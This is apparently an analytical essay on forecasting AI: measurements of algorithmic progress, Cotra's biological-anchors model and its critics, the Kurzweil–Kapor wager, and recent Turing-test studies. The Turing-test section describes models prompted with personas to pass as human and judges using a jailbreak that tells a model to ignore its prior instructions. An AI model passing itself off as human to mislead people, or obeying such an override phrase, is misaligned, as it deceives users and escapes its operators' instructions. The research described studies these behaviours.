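The highest prominent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, which also published Grace's study. The 60-fold figure is an average, with subjective weights, of the trends at different levels of capability. Each trend tracks the least training compute that any model had so far needed to reach that level. The median trend was only 16-fold a year, and the author's overall guess was 20-fold.

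Catch-up rates describe how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, which can be much faster than the rate at which new abilities appear. One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, though nobody could have trained the small model that way without it. Forecasters should therefore not use a catch-up rate to predict when a machine will first pass the Turing test.

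Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho added that the guess might change from one day to the next. Underestimating this progress may have put the date in Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast more than a decade too late.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also determines whether algorithms or compute looks more important. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, compute accounts for 59 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If they improve 10-fold, its share is 41 per cent.

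### Removing one innovation at a time

A regression can estimate how much methods improved without identifying which innovations were responsible. An ablation experiment tests innovations one at a time. Researchers take a modern model, replace one component with its older equivalent, retrain the model, and measure how much more computing it needs to reach the same score.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested algorithmic innovations on a small language model with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the innovations made surprisingly little difference.

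| Innovation | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| Newer activation function, which shapes each unit's response | 1.17× |
| Better placement of the step that keeps signals in range | 1.87× |
| Newer optimizer, which decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

The combined gain was also smaller than the separate estimates implied. Multiplying them predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. A likely explanation is that designers fit the parts of a model to one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in the older model it came from.

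Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold at this small scale, even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test. The regression had given 22,000-fold. If both results are roughly right, most of the gain must be absent from small models.

### Transformers and scale

The largest change in language-model design during this period was the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network, of which the LSTM was the standard version, processes text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, a design introduced in 2017, can use any earlier word directly when it processes each new one.

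Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and measured how the rest fell with training compute, *C*:

- transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

With ten times as much computing, the remaining loss falls by 19 per cent for a transformer and 14 per cent for an LSTM. This difference compounds, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing budget nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The transformer was 8 times as efficient at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. By extrapolation, it would be about 77 times as efficient with the computing budgets of 2017. With those of 2023, even an early style of transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

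A second innovation also matters more at large scale. In 2020 an influential study led developers to put most of any extra computing into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction, which concerns only how to divide a budget, was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else they counted was worth 2.6:

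352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their own total, before rounding, is 3,360. The two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it, counted in doublings.

They describe the remaining gap between 3,360 and the regression's 22,000 as a factor of 6.5. This understates the gap, because the 3,360 figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000 figure starts in 2014. One halving every 8 months over the full eleven years would give about 93,000-fold, so the gap is closer to a factor of 28. Better data, innovations they left out, or an overestimate in the regression might explain it.

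The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10^17 FLOP and the compute budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860, even when the curves are fixed at a point within the experiment's range. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

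Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than this experiment implies. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain grows with the amount of computation. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

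### Why the two contributions cannot be fully separated

If these results hold, most of the gain came from combining a new method with more computing, as with SAT solvers, so the progress cannot be fully divided between hardware and algorithms.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same design every year with a growing budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its efficiency would seem to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM trained to the same performance. It would show no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain.

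One could test the algorithm thesis by checking whether new methods would let old computers do as well as modern ones. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for intelligence. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, however, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer continue below the range of the experiment, they cross at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM is more efficient. A 1-MIPS machine would need about four months to do 10^13 operations. The transformer, at least, would therefore have been little use to McCarthy's contemporaries, although some unknown method might suit small machines better.

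Some modern methods do help at small scale. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, and Ho and colleagues report that newer training techniques cut its errors by 60 per cent without making it larger.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar.

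Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and training different combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. To compare models trained on different text, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger web crawl, and its makers trained a program to pick out the most useful pages.

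Changing both together gave a measured improvement of about 15-fold over the period, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give. That is 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of 3-fold. Patel and Han offer several reasons for the shortfall, including the small scale of their models and the omission of artificially generated text. They also suspect that filtering helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text as well.

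| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining image networks | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on language models | 3× | 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 5 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | 2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Ablation and scaling experiments | 2.1× | 11 months |
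| Epoch AI | Judgement from earlier studies | 10× | 4 months |
| Patel and Han | Retraining with old and new data | 1.6× | 18 months |

The experiments give lower rates than most of the studies of published models, partly because they are small and test a limited set of changes, so they probably miss some real progress. The studies of published models capture more of it, but they may also count the effects of larger budgets and of copying from stronger models as algorithmic progress.

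If data explains much of the improvement, that gives some support to the algorithm thesis, which holds that the date depends on knowledge as well as method. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Patel and Han, however, think better designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An efficiency figure from a small model would miss that contribution.

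The best-studied measurements also leave out the training that teaches a model to converse, which is a more serious omission for the Turing test. A model trained only to predict text tends to continue what it is given, so developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this further training can make a model much more useful without making its initial training more efficient.

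Finished models have also become more efficient to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold a year. Running efficiency affects when a home computer could run a conversational program, whereas training efficiency affects when anyone could produce one.

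### Does finding better algorithms take computing?

Hardware might also affect the date indirectly, if researchers need large computers to discover better methods. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* named computing for large experiments as a possible bottleneck. Small experiments can mislead, because some new algorithms work only at large scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones.

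Forethought goes further and argues that larger budgets make good ideas easier to recognize. If a well-built transformer is a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM at some scale, a badly built one might still be a hundred times as efficient, and the advantage would be obvious. With a small budget, the same mistakes could hide the advantage completely. On this view, someone else would soon have found the transformer if its inventors had not, provided that budgets kept growing.

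Some forecasters build this dependence into their models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in computing slows that progress too. It makes this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, and progress eventually stops if computing budgets stop growing. But it adds that researchers limited to a fixed amount of computing might look for different algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Past progress would then be a poor guide, because most of it happened while budgets were growing quickly.

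### What experts have said about the causes of progress

Surveys of experts give a rougher answer. Respondents to a survey published by Müller and Bostrom in 2016 chose what might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Some algorithmic approaches ranked highest, followed by computing hardware and then data. In a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, most respondents thought that unlimited computing would speed up progress by at least 50 per cent. The survey included no comparable question about data or talent, so it does not show whether they thought computing mattered more than either.

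Both surveys were about the future. A better test of the hardware and algorithm theses would be to ask how much slower past progress would have been with less hardware, less data or fewer new algorithms.

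## A forecast that combined brain estimates with algorithmic progress

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) was the most thorough attempt to repair the hardware thesis. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, as Carlsmith did his report on the brain. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and then when a developer could afford it. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That is a much higher bar than the Turing test, so her dates are not forecasts of when machines will pass it.

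On Cotra's assumptions, convincing conversation should come earlier. She described how a developer might automate customer service calls by training a language model on internet text, training it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improving it using people's ratings of its answers. She expected this to take less computation than most other kinds of training, because a model can learn to write sensible English by predicting a word or so at a time. Developers made the chatbots of the next few years in much the same way.

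### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started with Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She multiplied it by ten, because she judged the AI designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. If a model of that speed resembled existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training examples, and by extrapolation this one would need about 10^13. The training compute is then a product of three numbers:

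training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback. That is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be months for learning to run a research project. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, which leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of about a hundred million.

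She therefore split this approach into three cases and added three other ways of getting a figure from biology. She gave each of the six a probability of being the one that would work with the least computation, using the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis for the training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up, raised about a thousandfold | 5% |
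| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10% |
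| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems like a tiny worm's were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The lifetime anchor is closest to Moravec's reasoning. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra gave this anchor little weight, partly because if so little computing were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

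### Turning the requirement into a date

Cotra then projected three trends. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output. The computing that a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years.

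A simplified version of the calculation takes the medium horizon, with 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) per example, and a halving time of two and a half years for algorithms:

- Needed with 2020 algorithms: 10^16 × 30,000 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP.
- Affordable in 2025: AlphaStar's developers got about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At four times as much per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms four times as efficient make this worth 1.6 × 10^27.
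- Gap: a factor of 1.9 million, or 20.8 doublings.
- Growth per year: 0.5 doublings from spending, 0.4 from prices and 0.4 from algorithms, a total of 1.3.

Dividing 20.8 by 1.3 gives 16 years, and so a date of 2041.

Cotra's median was 2052. Her distributions for training compute centre about ten times higher than this product, which adds two or three years. She also assumed that the trends would eventually level off, and she gave some probability to far more demanding anchors. Scott Alexander summarized the result in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Cotra released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

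### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that no calculation of this kind could work. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything. He argued that they use computing just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a great deal in parallel and very little in sequence. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, which allows methods that would be hopeless for a brain.

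In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. As a warning, he cited the 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected supercomputers to perform 10^13 operations a second by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in time without leading to human-level AI.

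The comparison with energy shows that matching what a brain consumes is not enough to produce a mind. It is a weaker argument against using computing to help predict progress, because researchers have measured how language models improve as training compute grows. But those measurements don't show how much computing would be enough for transformative AI, and Cotra's estimate of that amount still depended on the brain.

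Yudkowsky objected more specifically to the algorithm term. If the computing needed for a task halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the methods of 2006 with 50 times as much computing should then have matched the best AI of 2021. He found this unbelievable, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with several layers. Cotra's rate also implied that methods from before the transformer could have produced the 2019 language model GPT-2 with only about twice the computing. The later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found a far larger advantage for the transformer, which supports his objection.

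He also argued that the forecast date would probably be too late, because knowledge accumulates and people look for methods that need less computation. But he questioned whether the same reasoning would have worked in the past. In 1988 it would have suggested that Moravec's date was too late, when in fact it was too early. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, which outweighed any savings from better methods.

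### A latest date instead of a likely one

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had already conceded much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He said that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training that the model describes, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He still valued the model because a developer who can afford that training can also use any cheaper method that someone discovers first. The year when the training becomes affordable is therefore a rough latest date for transformative AI.

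Cotra projected that developers could afford extremely large training runs by 2060. By then, they would also have had about forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at at least 10 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he added that Cotra's report had explicitly allowed for entirely different approaches to AI.

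This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it supports only the latest date in the forecast. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, a latest date of 2060 is still correct. But Karnofsky also said he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of it arriving by 2036 above 50 per cent. A latest date can't justify that view, which he based mainly on a judgement that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data and methods. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate and thought 2040 was the earliest median one could plausibly defend.

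### Alexander's review

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked much too late, although it was too early to know for certain. Alexander revisited the forecast that February in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and reported that most current estimates for human-level AI ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

Alexander found that several of her inputs had held up well. Her projections of spending and the price of computing were close, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. AI had also kept improving as developers used more computing, as she had assumed. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which added something to the growth in computing. Her large error was in estimating algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year. Alexander used 200 per cent, a threefold gain each year, as the actual rate.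 On that figure, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Measured in doublings, the error about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of that shortfall. *Takeoff speeds update* suggests a larger error about hardware. It puts actual growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in a later model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. If the error about algorithms was the same size, it explains only about half of this wider gap, and faster-than-predicted growth in physical computing explains the rest.

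Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time for AlexNet and lengthened it, because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She admitted to having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Lengthening the halving time caused about a third of her error. The rest came from using the AlexNet result, which measured progress on a fairly easy task. Alexander argues that gains are faster on harder ones.

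He reports that recalculating Davidson's model with the new data gives a date of 2030. That is 23 years earlier than Cotra's median of 2053, but the new data account for only thirteen of those years. Davidson had already moved the median to 2043 by adding a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had noticed part of the problem two years after Cotra's report. He expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain rates. With a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given more probability to early dates. Alexander says it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

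One of Alexander's arguments seems mistaken. The research group METR rates AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and by then agents could complete tasks of several hours. Alexander took this to rule out the short-horizon anchor, because agents had passed that level without transforming the world. But Cotra's horizon is the time a model needs for feedback during *training*. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now work for hours, that is evidence that short-horizon training goes further than she expected.

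### Criticism of the review

Critics replied that Alexander had judged the method too favorably when he wrote that no new approach had upset the forecast, as Yudkowsky had expected one would. They pointed to models that reason at length before answering, which get better results by using more inference compute. These models had improved quickly without the hundredfold increases in training compute that separated earlier generations. Alexander had considered this change and judged it too small to matter in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. The critics are right that the change lies outside Cotra's model, which has no term for extra inference compute. But inference becomes expensive as its use grows, so it may not replace larger training runs for long.

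They also objected to averaging over the anchors. One argued that the computation done by ancient worms has so little to do with building AI that including it should make readers suspicious of the other estimates. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors nearly cancel out, and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. This supports keeping the date if the extreme anchors are dropped, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is a good estimate.

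Another critic suspected that social pressure had shaped the conclusion, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from. The critic noted that her 2022 update had shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so the model left room for adjustment. Neither argument establishes what Cotra would have done.

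Soon afterwards, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a more technical problem that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had noticed in the allowance for AI being less efficient than the brain. Cotra had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and estimated from them that AI was about 300 times worse than the brain. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model treats the answer as a measure of 2020 algorithms and adds later progress on top. If the computing needed halves every two and a half years, moving the starting point by twenty years changes it by a factor of 256.

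Cotra's final adjustment was only tenfold, so it affects the published date less than a factor of 300 would. She had also compared AI systems with animals, judging AlphaStar to be about as sophisticated as a bee, and that comparison does depend on the algorithms of the time. Even so, a tenfold change in the model's speed matters more here than in Moravec's formula, because a faster model also has more parameters and needs more examples. Its training compute rises by a factor of about 10^1.8, or 63, which is six doublings. In the simplified calculation, removing the adjustment would bring the date forward by four to five years.

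### Changing only the software term

A good hardware projection can still give a date one or two decades off if the assumed rate of algorithmic progress is wrong. The table repeats the simplified calculation with the same computer prices and spending, changing only that rate. The long horizon is 3 × 10^7 seconds, about a year, per example.

| Computing needed for a fixed task | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
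|---|---|---|
| Halves every 30 months, the middle of Cotra's range | 2041 | 2052 |
| Halves every 16 months, as for AlexNet | 2037 | 2043 |
| Falls threefold every year | 2031 | 2035 |

The last row assumes that the fast rate continues, but Cotra limited the total gain from algorithms to at most 100,000-fold. A threefold yearly gain would reach that limit by about 2031. With the limit, the long-horizon date would be about 2044 instead of 2035, so a forecaster needs to know when algorithmic progress will slow as well as how fast it is now.

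The threefold rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of six to eight months for the halving time, but Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain each year. At the tenfold rate, the medium-horizon date would have been the middle of 2026. Nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution had happened by then, so either the rate is too high for this forecast, the training requires more computing than the medium horizon implies, or something other than computing is limiting developers.

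## Controlled Turing tests and the standard for passing

Whether a hardware forecast correctly predicted when machines would pass the Turing test depends on the rules of the test. Kurzweil chose his rules in 2002, when he made a bet on the result, and they are much stricter than those of the controlled tests that language models have passed since.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would, with $20,000 at stake for a charity of the winner's choice. They published their arguments and the rules as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

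Kapor argued that people think as creatures with bodies, and that pleasure, pain, emotion and relationships shape what they know. Much of this knowledge is never put into words. He could imagine a machine winning a television quiz, which calls for recalling facts, but he doubted that one that hadn't lived a human life could keep passing as human under a judge's probing questions.

Kurzweil relied on the forecast from his books that faster computers and brain scanning would let researchers copy the brain's methods. He agreed that emotion is central to human intelligence, but he saw it as part of what the brain does, so a working model of the brain would include it. A machine could have a virtual body if it needed one.

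The machines that have come closest to passing are language models, which neither man described. Developers built them without copying the brain, and the models draw on a vast amount of text written by people, without having bodies or human lives themselves.

The rules call for three judges, one computer and three people, known as foils, who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The computer then has to succeed in two votes:

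- Verdict: at least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Ranking: each judge ranks the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is harder to pass than it looks. If the judges could not tell the four apart and ranked them at random, the computer would fail about 44 per cent of the time, and so would a person secretly taking its place. A machine therefore has to seem more human than most people do to be fairly sure of passing.

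The bet runs until the end of 2029. None of the experiments described below settles it, because none used the bet's two-hour interviews or voting rules.

### Five minutes with a person and a machine

Jones and Bergen (2026) report the most thorough test in Turing's three-player format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released two five-minute experiments in a 2025 preprint and added a longer one to the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

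Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for the five-minute games. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. The machine replied after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages, so a typical judge sent each witness only about four.

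The study tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Some of the models also got a persona prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
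|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance at identifying the person. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed with the persona prompt. Without it, they passed among the Prolific participants but failed among the students.

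Turing's forecast was easier to satisfy, since it required a win rate of only 30 per cent. With the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 reached that threshold even without a persona. But ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific participants, so a machine can get close to that threshold with very little ability.

The persona made a large difference, although the shorter prompt was already fairly helpful. The shorter prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, and gave it recent news and details of the study. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. They argue that using it is fair, since every program needs instructions and ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that someone wrote. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports Bergen's view that the models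 can seem human but are less able to work out what that takes.

A prompt of about a page raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent with hardly any extra computing. If the date of a pass depends on when someone thinks of the right prompt, forecasters can't predict it exactly from trends in the price of computing.

The number of witnesses also matters. In an earlier study that Jones and Bergen describe, judges talked to one witness at a time and took GPT-4o for a person 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona. When judges compared the same model, without a persona, to a real person, they chose it as the human only 21 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen also cite two earlier three-player tests, one of them by Temtsin and colleagues, in which judges identified older models more than 90 per cent of the time.

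### Showing that judges cannot tell

A win rate of 50 per cent is weak evidence by itself. Inattentive judges who clicked at random would pick the machine half the time, however bad it was. Statisticians call this the problem of confirming a null result. An experiment that finds no difference between people and machines may only have been too insensitive to detect one.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA for this reason. The judges picked out the person in 77 per cent of the games against it, far more often than expected by chance, so they were paying attention and could detect a poor imitator in this format.

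They also tested the stronger claim that a machine would win significantly *more* than half its games, a result random clicking could produce only by luck. GPT-4.5 with a persona did this in both groups, but LLaMa-3.1 did it only among the Prolific participants.

The case for LLaMa-3.1 is therefore weaker. It won 49 of its 108 games against the students, which is not significantly below half. But a simple 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the true rate could be 40 per cent, in which case the students could tell the difference fairly often. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to decide beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore, then run enough games to show that the real difference is smaller.

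GPT-4.5's result has the opposite problem. Judges chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were responding to something that separates it from people, and a judge who always picked the witness who seemed *less* human would usually have been right. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ from one another in this way. If both witnesses were people, judges might well prefer one for their personality or way of expressing themselves, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. They add that the human witnesses had no coaching, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

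The three-player format also prevents judges from calling almost everyone human, an easy mistake when they question one witness at a time. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes a test at Université Paris Cité in which this happened. Seven language models from about the middle of 2025 acted as judges. Each could put up to ten questions to a hidden partner, who was either one of 20 volunteers or another model. The judges recognized the volunteers as human in 123 of 140 tests, but they caught only three of the 49 machines that had minimal instructions to seem human, and none of those with detailed instructions. Because they called nearly every witness human, their success with the volunteers is very weak evidence that they could tell humans from machines.

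### What gave the machines away

Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of their five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions Turing imagined an interrogator asking.

The judges who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model drop its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had read before. Few judges tried either, so it isn't clear whether the tricks worked or whether skilful judges were more likely to use them. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful.

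That last result counts against Kapor's expectation that a machine without a body would fail on such questions. Jones and Bergen suggest that models learn convincing answers from the huge amount of text people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor could still reply that four messages leave no time to follow up an answer, whereas the judges in his wager have two hours.

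When the judges explained their choices, they mostly cited style, such as typing errors and informal wording (27 per cent), or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Some had only a feeling they could not explain. They had reason to neglect knowledge, because language models can answer more questions than almost anyone, so a correct answer to a hard question no longer suggests a person, though a wrong one may. Judges were most accurate when they chose a witness as the human for not knowing something, or paid attention to how directly each witness dealt with questions.

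The students were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but this explains little of the gap in accuracy, because they were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that both groups used. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human witness, whom they could ask about local lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games.

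### Longer conversations

Turing mentioned a length of five minutes, which critics of the test have long thought too short. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages.

Both language models passed again. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, barely a statistically significant majority, and LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent. ELIZA's win rate fell to 17 per cent. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not explain their earlier results.

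The extra time may still have helped the judges. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1 won 65 per cent of the five-minute games and 56 per cent of the 15-minute games, while ELIZA's rate fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Neither fall is statistically significant by itself, but both are about the size one would expect if judges made some use of the time. If LLaMa-3.1 lost another nine percentage points each time the conversation tripled in length, it would win fewer than 40 per cent of two-hour games. But two measurements cannot establish such a trend, and Jones and Bergen found no link between accuracy and the number of messages within the 15-minute games.

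A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not repeat the longer test with students, who had been harder to fool. In the five-minute test, students judged LLaMa-3.1 to be the human only 45 per cent of the time. Its pass at 15 minutes therefore holds for paid online participants but may not hold for judges who share a background with the human witness.

### Reading a conversation and asking the questions

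*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) is the largest recent study, with 72,191 tests, most of them in a much easier format. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three visual ones, then asked 1,916 human judges whether each answer came from a person or a machine.

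They summarize the results with a score called imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

A score of 1 means judges are always right, and 0.5 is what they would get by guessing. The detailed results below come from the study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* The scores for the visual tasks were calculated from the percentages.

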